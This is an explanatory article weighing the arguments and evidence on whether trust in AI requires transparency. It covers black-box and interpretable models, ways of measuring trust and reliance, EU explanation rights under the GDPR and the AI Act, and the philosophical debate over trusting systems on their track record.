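# Does trust in AI require transparency? The arguments and the evidence on black-box models

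## What trust, transparency and acceptance mean, and how they are measured

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are black-box models, which means people cannot follow how the model gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Transparency is the availability of information about how a system works or why it gave a particular output. Many researchers hold that trust in AI depends on transparency, and the same view appears in ethics guidelines and laws. Others defend black-box models, mainly arguing that the most accurate system is sometimes one that nobody can understand. The dispute is older than today's chatbots, and much of it concerns models that predict who will fall ill, repay a loan or commit another crime, for example.

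A medical project in the mid-1990s aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate model. On one set of patient records it scored 0.86 on a standard measure of accuracy, the probability that a model ranks a patient who died as riskier than one who survived (guessing scores 0.5). Logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient, scored 0.77. On a second set of records the network's lead was only about 0.02. The project went ahead with logistic regression.

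The reason was that a third kind of model, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Using this pattern to send asthmatics home would have put them in danger. The logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it. They also knew ways to repair the network on this point, but they worried about errors they had not thought to look for. For example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk too, for the same reason.

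### Three claims about transparency and trust

The slogan that transparency is a prerequisite for trust runs together three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

The descriptive claim is that people *will not* trust AI systems without transparency. This is a prediction about behaviour, so researchers can test it by offering people opaque and transparent systems and recording which ones they accept and follow.

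The normative claim is that people *should not* trust black-box models. Surveys cannot settle this, because people's trust or distrust may be misplaced. The answer depends partly on technical questions, such as whether looking inside a model exposes faults that testing misses and whether a good track record can substitute for understanding how the model works. The question is also partly moral, because someone whose loan application is rejected by a model may be owed a reason even if the model never makes a mistake.

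The policy claim is that organisations should not deploy AI systems without transparency, at least for important decisions. Judging this claim requires weighing drawbacks and alternatives. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin considers one version in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. How much the ban would forbid depends on how often an equally good readable model exists.

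The pneumonia project supports the normative claim and perhaps the policy claim, but not the descriptive claim that nobody will trust black boxes. The network would have harmed no asthmatics if doctors had refused to follow it, so the researchers' caution makes sense only if doctors might well have followed it. In general, the warning against trusting black boxes matters most where people are willing to trust them.

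Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with ethical principles for AI. Transparency and explainability were the principles most often connected with trust, in 108 papers, followed by accountability and reliability with 23 each. Many of the 108 papers assumed that transparency builds trust. Some reported experimental results, but these did not make clear when transparency builds trust or for whom.

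### Complexity, secrecy and explanation

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box, functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and functions that are proprietary. The pneumonia network was the first kind, since the people who trained it had full access to it and still could not tell what it had learned. The standard example of the second is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, but experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. Publishing a large neural network would do little to make it understandable, because its parameters run to billions of numbers.

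In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) uses a thought experiment to examine what makes a model too complex to follow. It starts with a kind of model that everyone regards as transparent, such as a small decision tree (a short chain of if-then questions). Søgaard then adds one property of neural networks and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Nonlinearity doesn't make it opaque, because small decision trees are already nonlinear and people can read them easily. Size does, because no reader could explain why, in general, a tree with a million nested conditions gives the outputs it does, even though each step is trivial. These conclusions rest on Søgaard's judgement rather than trials with readers, but they are hard to dispute. They imply that no family of models is transparent at every size, and that even a simple formula becomes a black box if it has enough terms.

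There are likewise two ways to give people reasons for an output. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. Rudin's example consists entirely of one rule, which predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. The other is to give a post hoc explanation, produced by applying a separate method to a black box afterwards. It may be a list of the facts that seem to have affected the output most, or a statement that the bank would have approved a rejected applicant's loan if the applicant had $1,000 less debt.

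Post hoc explanations can be wrong about the model they describe. Rudin argues that they must be, at least in places, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while using different inputs. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, it built a simple linear model of the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The COMPAS formula is secret, so outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. Legal requirements for explanation are often unclear about whether the explanation must be faithful to the model.

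### Trust, trustworthiness, acceptance and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when it could fail them. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Duenser and Douglas stress that improving a system does not automatically improve people's opinion of it, and that people can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. They also point out that much apparent trust in AI is trust in the company behind it. Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but not trust it, because a machine cannot betray anyone.

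If trust means depending on something despite uncertainty, then a person who can check every step of a model needs less trust in it. This complicates the claim that trust in AI requires transparency. Duenser and Douglas report a similar argument that transparency is better suited to managing a lack of trust than to creating trust.

Acceptance is agreeing to use a system or to be subject to its decisions. Reliance is following a system's output in practice, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. In the pneumonia case, a doctor who acts on the risk score relies on it, while the patient can only accept or refuse treatment at a hospital that works this way.

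### How researchers measure them

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. After working with a system, participants rate statements about its reliability or competence, typically on a five-point scale. Some researchers use established questionnaires, such as Human-Computer Trust or Trust in Automation, and others write a single statement of their own. The answers record participants' attitudes but do not show how they would act.

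Researchers often measure acceptance by having people choose between systems. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members who heard expert witnesses over five days. The jurors voted on three imaginary systems: one with a full explanation and below-expert accuracy, one with a partial explanation and expert-level accuracy, and one with no explanation and better-than-expert accuracy. Unlike a questionnaire, such a vote makes people decide how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. But their decision depends on accuracy levels that the organisers made up, and it is easier to vote for a system than to live with its decisions. Experiments on algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgement over an algorithm's equal or better judgement, often use choices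 too.

Researchers measure reliance by what people do. For yes-or-no decisions, two common measures are the agreement rate and the switch rate. The agreement rate is the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the system's. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. The two can give very different impressions. Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans, independently agrees with the system on 80, and switches to its answer on 5 of the other 20. The agreement rate is 85 percent and the switch rate is 25 percent.

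Neither rate shows whether people were wise to follow the system. To judge that, researchers have to separate good advice from bad, and they do so in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten took the traditional approach, which counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Another ten looked only at cases where the advice could make a difference. They measured how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resisted incorrect advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, which limits both groups of studies.

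When the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk of complications at 40 percent, sees a model's estimate of 60 percent, and settles on 50 percent. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the model, and a value of 1 means the doctor adopted its estimate.

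After receiving advice, people usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. Going halfway is sensible when two independent estimates are about equally good, so most people in these studies gave advice too little weight.

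An average of 0.3 on this measure may describe someone who always moves 30 percent of the way toward the advice, or someone who ignores the advice seven times in ten and copies it the other three. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, therefore recommend looking at the whole distribution. The ratio is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and erratic when the two are close. When people overshoot the advice, the ratio exceeds 1, and researchers must decide how to treat these values. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows the common practice of setting them to 1.

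How the weight of advice is calculated can change the result. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compared a company's AI with the participant's personal AI. When the weight of advice was averaged person by person, excluding small gaps, it was 0.38 for the company's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A pooled calculation, in which rounds with large gaps count for more, gave 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the personal one, reversing their order. The confidence intervals of the pooled figures overlap widely, so neither order is secure.

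### Why stated trust and reliance diverge

An experiment from March 2026 indicates that questionnaires and behaviour measure different things, so the choice between them matters. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people online, of whom 298 completed the study. The participants imagined working in a university's student support office. Each saw the records of 15 real students and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out, with the help of an AI system's prediction. The researchers had fixed the predictions so that 11 of the 15 were right, which is about as accurate as people are without help.

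Half the participants saw the prediction immediately, and half had to commit to an answer first. Within each half, some also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts most in line with the prediction. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were correct. At the end everyone filled in a shortened Human-Computer Trust questionnaire.

Stated trust averaged 3.22 out of 5, and participants agreed with the AI in 73 percent of cases. Those who had answered first switched in 35 percent of their disagreements with it. Stated trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in each. The two behavioural rates correlated with each other at 0.70.

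That contrast makes the behavioural measures look somewhat better than they are. Every switch also counts as an agreement, so the two rates are bound to be correlated. Fifteen yes-or-no decisions are also a noisy measure of a person's habits, which lowers correlations. Some factors affected trust or reliance but not both, which is better evidence that the two are distinct. Participants who felt they knew the subject reported more trust in the AI but did not follow it more. Having to answer first had no overall effect on stated trust but increased overreliance, contrary to the earlier finding that suggested this procedure was a safeguard. The stakes were imaginary, and Spillner and colleagues caution that this may have affected both trust and reliance. Earlier studies disagree about how closely the two are linked. Love and colleagues cite one that found a strong relationship and others that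 found large gaps.

Trust and reliance can differ for ordinary reasons. A person whose own guesses happen to match the system's will often agree with it, even without trusting it. Self-confidence and the perceived risk of the decision also affect whether people follow advice. Sometimes people have no alternative. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students called AI bad at mathematics but used it anyway, one of them because it was the only help available at two in the morning. This seriously complicates the descriptive claim, because people may say they distrust a black box and still follow it.

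People's reliance on an AI can also fail to match its trustworthiness. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with chatbots that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable chatbot 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded participants 48 percent of the time and the one that was always right 38 percent. Jones and colleagues do not treat that gap as a real difference. The questions were deliberately hard, with students in a preliminary test getting 47 percent right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

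## The case that trust requires transparency

Supporters of transparency argue that seeing how a system works lets people check more than its answers. Their three main arguments are that testing misses some faults, that organisations owe reasons to the people they make decisions about, and that people who trust a system without grounds are only hoping it works. These arguments call for different kinds of transparency.

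### Faults that tests miss

A model can do well in tests by relying on patterns that will not hold once people use it. Developers usually test a model on records set aside from the same collection they trained it on. If the collection contains a misleading pattern, the test records contain it too, and a model that relies on the pattern gets a better score. A high score therefore cannot rule out that the model relies on such a pattern, and people who cannot read the model may discover the problem only when it fails. Proponents of this argument conclude that nobody should depend on a model they cannot read when its failure could get someone injured or imprisoned.

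Rudin gives the example of a neural network for X-ray images that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and identified the type of machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help a model predict illness even though it isn't part of the image's medical content. Predictions would get worse at a hospital that used its machines differently. Rudin argues that nobody would have missed this problem in an interpretable model. But the researchers who built the network did notice it, and testing at other hospitals can also catch this kind of fault, so people can detect some errors without a visible process.

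The asthma pattern in the pneumonia project would have been harder to catch. It would have appeared at every hospital that sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, so the network could have passed tests at all of them. The pattern becomes dangerous only when doctors act on the model and start sending asthmatics home. Researchers could have compared the network's predictions for the same patient with and without asthma, but only if they already suspected a problem with asthma. They can find faults that nobody suspects only by reading the model or trying it on patients. The argument for transparency is therefore strongest when using a model changes the practices that produced its data. Even then, reading the model helps only if the reader knows enough medicine to find the rule strange.

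Rudin does not think post hoc explanations can serve the same purpose. One common kind is a map that highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. In Rudin's example, the map for a photograph of a dog is nearly the same whether it is meant to explain why the image might show a Siberian husky or a flute. The map shows which parts of the image mattered but not what the network did with them. Adding an explanation also gives people looking for a fault two models to examine instead of one.

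Sellers of black boxes may also have little reason to look for faults. Rudin points out that a mistake in a complicated risk score can keep someone in prison for extra years, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Rudin concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and reports never having found such a decision that needed a complete black box in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice and finance. This conclusion is much easier to accept if interpretable models are about as accurate as black boxes, as Rudin believes they usually are.

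### Reasons that people can contest

Suppose a bank's model rejects 100 loan applications and 95 of the rejections are correct. The other five applicants cannot use the model's overall accuracy to show that they were wrongly rejected. To contest the decision, they need to know what it was based on. If the bank cannot tell them, their right to contest it is of little use. According to this argument, organisations should not use a black box, however accurate, for decisions that people are entitled to contest.

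The COMPAS risk score, used in court cases, needs 130 or more facts about each person. Rudin asks what would happen if staff mistyped 1 percent of them. If the errors were independent, roughly 73 percent of forms would contain at least one (1 − 0.99^130). Many of the errors might not matter, but a defendant who cannot see how the facts count toward the score cannot tell which errors are worth challenging.

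Judges can be misled too. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, which the judge is supposed to consider separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who thinks the score already includes seriousness may give it no further weight.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, makes the same argument about credit, insurance, jobs and housing. BEUC says that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they cannot see why an algorithm decided against them.

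Contesting a decision may not require an interpretable model. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which facts the bank used and how they affected the result, and an accurate explanation of a black box could provide that. The applicant also needs to be able to ask whether those facts were good reasons for the rejection. Telling applicants that their postcode lowered their score does not justify penalising them for it, but without that explanation they would not know to question it.

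This argument supports the policy claim more directly than it supports any claim about trust, because a right to contest decisions is useful even to people who distrust the system, perhaps especially to them.

### Trust needs grounds

The philosopher von Eschenbach (2021) argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* that trust requires transparency. On this account of trust, one person trusts another to do something only if they have good reason to believe that the other person is competent and will act on their behalf, in keeping with their interests and values.

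Von Eschenbach illustrates the difference with a broker. A client strongly committed to fighting climate change gives the broker money to invest. The broker knows about this commitment but puts the money into coal power and earns a good return. The client got the return they wanted but can still reasonably feel betrayed, because it matters how the broker earned it. To judge whether the broker is trustworthy, the client needs some idea of how and why the broker makes decisions.

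The same reasoning applies to an AI system. A good track record is evidence that the system is competent, but not that it gets its results in an acceptable way. One example is Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 patients. It predicted future illnesses, including diabetes, schizophrenia and some cancers, better than simpler methods, but the researchers could not tell how it made its predictions. In von Eschenbach's view, people may have good reason to rely on such a system but not to trust it.

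This argument calls for transparency about the reasons for a decision. A patient needs to know why the system recommended a particular treatment, in terms that connect with the patient's interests. A list of every number inside the neural network would not help the patient, just as a complete description of the broker's brain would not help the client.

The argument depends on a richer meaning of "trust" than many researchers use. If trust is simply a willingness to depend on a system that could fail, then years of good results in similar cases give people a reason to trust it rather than merely hope it works. The argument is right that a track record can leave something out. A lending model might predict defaults accurately by penalising people from certain neighbourhoods, and its accuracy alone would not reveal this. But an auditor could find out by comparing the results for different neighbourhoods,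 without looking inside the model, so opacity removes only some of the grounds for trust.

Von Eschenbach concludes that transparency is essential, though not for everyone, and that measures such as ethics audits can add to it. Most users will never understand a deep neural network, even with explanations, so the people and institutions around it have to earn their trust. In a hospital, the patient trusts the doctor, the doctor trusts the technician, and the technician understands enough about the model to judge it. The technician is the weak point, because if nobody in the chain understands the model, everyone in it still has to rely on the model's track record.

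### The argument from medicine

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) defend transparency on the grounds that it can benefit patients. They are answering critics who say that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand puts patients' lives at risk. They argue that a correct prediction helps a patient only if the doctor responds to it well, and that doctors may respond better to a model they understand.

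A less accurate model could prevent more mistakes if doctors accept a larger share of its corrections. Suppose doctors working alone would misdiagnose 20 out of 100 patients. A black box could correct 14 of these mistakes, and an interpretable model could correct 10. If doctors accept half of the black box's corrections and nine in ten of the interpretable model's, the black box prevents 7 mistakes and the interpretable model prevents 9.

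Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm they considered opaque. They also cite a 2019 study in which some medical practitioners wanted an AI system only to point out suspicious areas of an image. These practitioners did not need high accuracy, because a pathologist would examine each area anyway. For this purpose, knowing why the system had picked an area could matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

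The paper adds that even if doctors prefer interpretable models out of prejudice, designers have a practical reason to respect that preference, because a system that doctors refuse to use helps nobody. This does not show that the doctors are right, and the reason would disappear if they got used to black boxes.

The argument also depends on doctors accepting more good advice without accepting more bad advice. If a readable model also makes its mistakes more convincing, the advantage shrinks or disappears. Hatherley and colleagues oppose a general rule of always preferring the more accurate system. They do not say that hospitals should reject black boxes, which they think could bring substantial benefits.

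### From ethics guidelines to law

Duenser and Douglas cite an analysis of 36 documents on ethical principles for AI, which identified transparency and explainability as one of eight major themes. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, list transparency as one of seven requirements and describe it as crucial for users' trust. They still allow black boxes, but call for other measures when an explanation is not possible, such as records that auditors can trace. Under the guidelines, how much explanation is necessary depends on how serious a mistake would be.

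Unlike the guidelines, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law in force since 2018, is binding. When a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". They can usually also give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

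The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk using an automated assessment. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency claimed that trade secrets allowed it to withhold any further information. The information it had already given her suggested that her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

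An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman should receive the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her on each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated in the same way, so that she could check the formula. The Court of Justice held instead that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. However complex the calculation is, the agency has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used. If the agency believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

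The court based this right on people's need to contest decisions. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that does not match the real calculation. But the court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, for example that an applicant with less debt would have got the loan. Rudin considers such statements inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person. Under the ruling, companies can keep using black boxes if they can give an honest and understandable account of how the decision came about.

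The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it calls high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or score people's credit. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says the law is meant to ensure that Europeans can trust AI, and argues that when nobody can find out why a system made a decision, it may be hard to tell whether, for example, an employer treated a job applicant unfairly.

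Article 13 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously harms someone's interests. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right covers decisions in which a human took part. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an article arguing that the right may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

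As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

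It is less clear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. It was not postponed, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, the GDPR offers a firmer basis for demanding an explanation, at least when a decision is fully automated.

### O'Neill's objection

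The philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the link between transparency and trust in the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2002. She observed that institutions had become more open without winning more public trust, and that trust even seemed to have declined. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that an organisation can publish a great deal and still deceive people. Demands for openness can even encourage evasion. For example, someone who writes a reference knowing that the candidate will read it may leave out criticism, which makes the reference less informative.

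Something similar could happen with AI. A company that must explain its decisions has a reason to choose explanations that are hard to dispute, or to publish so much documentation that nobody can find the important parts. The Dun & Bradstreet case shows that a company can provide information about a decision without helping the person understand it.

The best reply is that O'Neill's objection applies to what people say about a system, and much less to a system that others can inspect. A lender can choose its words when it explains a rejection, but if it publishes its scoring rule, an applicant can enter their own details and check whether the rule gives the score they received. Duenser and Douglas similarly argue that an explanation still requires people to trust the developer to describe the system accurately. The reply supports interpretable models that outsiders can check, but gives much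 less support to post hoc explanations and company reports.

Publishing a rule could encourage people to change their answers just to get a better score. Rudin responds that a well-designed score should leave little room for this, since people should have to become more reliable borrowers to improve their credit scores. That is a reasonable aim, but many models use facts that are only loosely connected with what they predict, and people can sometimes change those facts without changing how likely the predicted outcome is.

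The reply also does not refute O'Neill's observation about declining trust. Transparency may well make people trust a system less, which is a problem for anyone who promotes it as a way to win acceptance, but not for the normative claim. An applicant who reads a scoring rule, finds a mistake in it and stops trusting it has good reason to do so.

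## The case for trusting black-box models

Most defenders of black-box models accept that examining how a model works can expose faults. But they argue that good results can be reason enough to rely on a model without examining it, as people already accept for medicines and human experts. A record of good results is evidence about cases like those in the record, so every version of this argument has to address what happens when a model meets new kinds of cases.

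### Holm's three uses for a black box

The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm published *In defense of the black box* in *Science* in 2019. Holm had informally asked colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering why they avoided methods such as deep learning. A large majority said the main reason was that they did not know how to interpret the results. Holm thought rejecting black boxes altogether was hasty, and described three situations in which they are useful.

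Trusting a black-box model can be reasonable when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one. Materials scientists often need to sort every pixel of an image into categories, which usually means outlining objects by hand. The job is so laborious that people design doctoral projects to include as little of it as possible. A neural network does it well but not perfectly, and a few disputed pixels matter little compared with the time saved.

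Holm also supports using a black box when it gives the best results available, even when mistakes would be serious. AI systems help radiologists find cancers with little controversy, partly because a doctor checks the answer. Driverless cars are more contentious because nobody can check a decision before the car acts on it. Holm expects them to become safer than human drivers eventually, and thinks injury and death figures can show when this happens. The decision to hand over control would still depend partly on values.

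The remaining use is as a source of ideas. Researchers trained a network to diagnose diabetic eye disease from images of the retina, and it did at least as well as a panel of eye specialists. It could also tell men's retinas from women's. Nobody had noticed such a difference, so researchers began to investigate it. This use requires hardly any trust, because researchers treat the output as a lead to follow up.

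A change in conditions can make a model no longer worth using. Suppose a right answer brings a benefit *b* and a wrong one does harm *c*. A model that is right 95 percent of the time is worth using if 0.95*b* is greater than 0.05*c*, which means the harm from a mistake must be less than 19 times the benefit of a right answer. If a new microscope or scanner reduces the accuracy to 80 percent, the harm must be less than 4 times the benefit. Labelling pixels would probably still be worthwhile, but diagnosing cancer might not be, and the user might not know that the accuracy had dropped.

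Holm acknowledges that black boxes can fail outside the conditions they were trained for, and that biased models can have hidden harms. The argument assumes that users can assess the harms and say what the best result would be. Holm also accepts that a black box cannot explain why a bridge collapses, so it is not enough when the aim is understanding.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

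In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends the use of black-box models in medicine. He thinks people who demand explanations take their standard from fields such as structural engineering, where experts know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand. Doctors often lack this kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have good reason to use these drugs because there is evidence that they work.

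Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, because of a theory that this made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

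London concludes that careful testing matters more than a plausible explanation. Choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they benefit patients in some other way. Hospitals should treat a model somewhat like a drug approved for particular conditions, and use it only for the exact task on which researchers have validated it. Researchers should test it on several sets of records, compare it with current care in trials on new patients, and keep auditing it afterwards.

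London uses this rule to reinterpret the pneumonia case. In London's view, the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care, which is a question about causes. London adds that readable models can encourage this mistake, because people who see a pattern may assume they can act on it.

This account of what went wrong is fair. London's rule would also have protected the asthmatics, since nobody had validated the network for deciding whom to send home. But the hospital would have had to notice that this was a different task from predicting deaths, and only a readable rule alerted the researchers.

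The comparison with drugs is weakest when conditions change. Lithium acts on human bodies, which work in much the same way in different hospitals and decades. A model's accuracy can also depend on how staff record symptoms or which scanner they use, and a hospital can change either in a week. A trial of a model may therefore go out of date much sooner than a trial of a drug. London's call for repeated audits addresses this problem, but hospitals would have to keep paying for them.

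### When results alone are enough

Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, give a reason to doubt London's picture of medicine. They say drug regulators do not normally approve a drug on trial results alone; they also want a detailed hypothesis about how it works. The example of lithium suggests that the hypothesis need not be settled, but regulators' interest in mechanisms shows that they see some value in explanations even when they have good trials.

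Rodu and Baiocchi ask when people can judge an algorithm entirely by its results. Developers often compare models in contests where everyone gets the same data and task, and an agreed score ranks the models on records the contestants have not seen. Winning shows that a model did better than its rivals on those data, but it does not justify using the model in the world, where the data keep changing and mistakes have consequences. Rodu and Baiocchi set four conditions for relying on results alone outside such contests. The table applies them to film recommendations and to a risk score that courts use to decide whom to jail.

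| Condition | Film recommendations | Risk score for jailing people |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: people can find out whether predictions were right | Users watch and rate the films | Nobody learns whether a jailed person would have reoffended |
| Adaptability: people can correct the model quickly enough | Developers can retrain it often | A recession may change crime before anyone can retrain it |
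| Resilience: those affected can tolerate the mistakes | A bad evening | Months or years in jail |
| Agnosis: those affected can accept a model that may conflict with their beliefs | Few people mind how it chose the film | Defendants are owed a reason, and some reasons would be immoral |

If a problem fails even one condition, people need to examine how the model works before they use it. Whether it meets them all depends on who gets a say. A trading firm with large reserves may not care why its model buys a share, as long as the firm makes money. A family whose savings are at stake may be unable to afford the losses or may object to some investments on ethical grounds. A health administrator can learn from a symptom checker's mistakes over thousands of patients, but an individual patient may get only one prediction.

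Rodu and Baiocchi imagine a court that holds a contest to choose a risk score. The most accurate entry is too complex to understand, the runner-up is secret, and the third is a simple formula that its developer will publish. The court picks the most accurate one. Public defenders would not need to understand the mathematics of any entry to object that accuracy in the contest was the wrong basis for choosing.

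The conditions can be matters of degree. In one study, researchers hand-labelled about 500 of 44,792 posts by members of the US Congress and used a model to label the rest. They checked only a few of the model's labels. Rodu and Baiocchi consider this acceptable because a mistake would have done little harm, but say higher stakes would call for more checking.

This approach deals with changing conditions more directly than Holm's or London's, because it requires adaptability. It also covers models that change the outcomes they predict, as the pneumonia network would have done. But monitoring detects failures only after they happen, so the approach works best where people can tolerate mistakes and learn from them. The framework therefore supports using black boxes to recommend films, but counts against using them in criminal courts.

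### Can a good record justify trust?

Philosophers have debated whether good results can justify trust in AI or only reliance on it. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but that those kinds are not appropriate for AI, and that the appropriate kinds do not require explanations.

In the Philosopher's Zone radio interview *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron starts with reliance, using the example of an alien device that someone finds in a field. The device recommends recipes, and over time its owner learns that it does this extremely well. Nobody can explain how it works, even in principle, but it seems perfectly reasonable to keep relying on it. Baron thinks the same applies to a medical model. Researchers can check its diagnoses against the diseases that patients really have, and repeat the check in different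 countries, without looking inside the model.

Accounts of trust differ on what it adds to reliance. On moderate accounts, people trust something when they rely on it without constantly questioning whether they should. A good record can justify this attitude too, and most people already have it towards technology they do not understand. On stronger accounts, trust involves expecting goodwill or a moral commitment. Someone who trusts a friend to look after their cat expects the friend to feel some obligation to do it. Baron agrees that this kind of trust requires understanding why the other person acts. But today's AI systems do not have minds that could feel goodwill, so it would be a mistake to trust them in this sense, even with an explanation.

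This answers part of von Eschenbach's argument about the broker who invests in coal. The client can reasonably want to know the broker's motives, but investment software has no motives. The client can still ask about the motives of the people who designed and sold the software. Baron accepts that people can trust or distrust these designers and sellers in the stronger sense, and *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* similarly says that the people and institutions around AI should be worthy of trust.

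Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate objects of trust. In *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Robertson defends Baron's argument as stronger than Fan allows. As Robertson puts it, Baron claims that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good enough evidence from past cases. The argument therefore depends largely on what evidence counts as good enough.

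The alien device is an easy case because a bad recipe is obvious at the first bite and spoils only one dinner, and most people's tastes change slowly. If the device began recommending doses of medicine, its success with recipes would give people little reason to follow its advice. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that past reliability alone cannot justify scientists' reliance on deep learning models.

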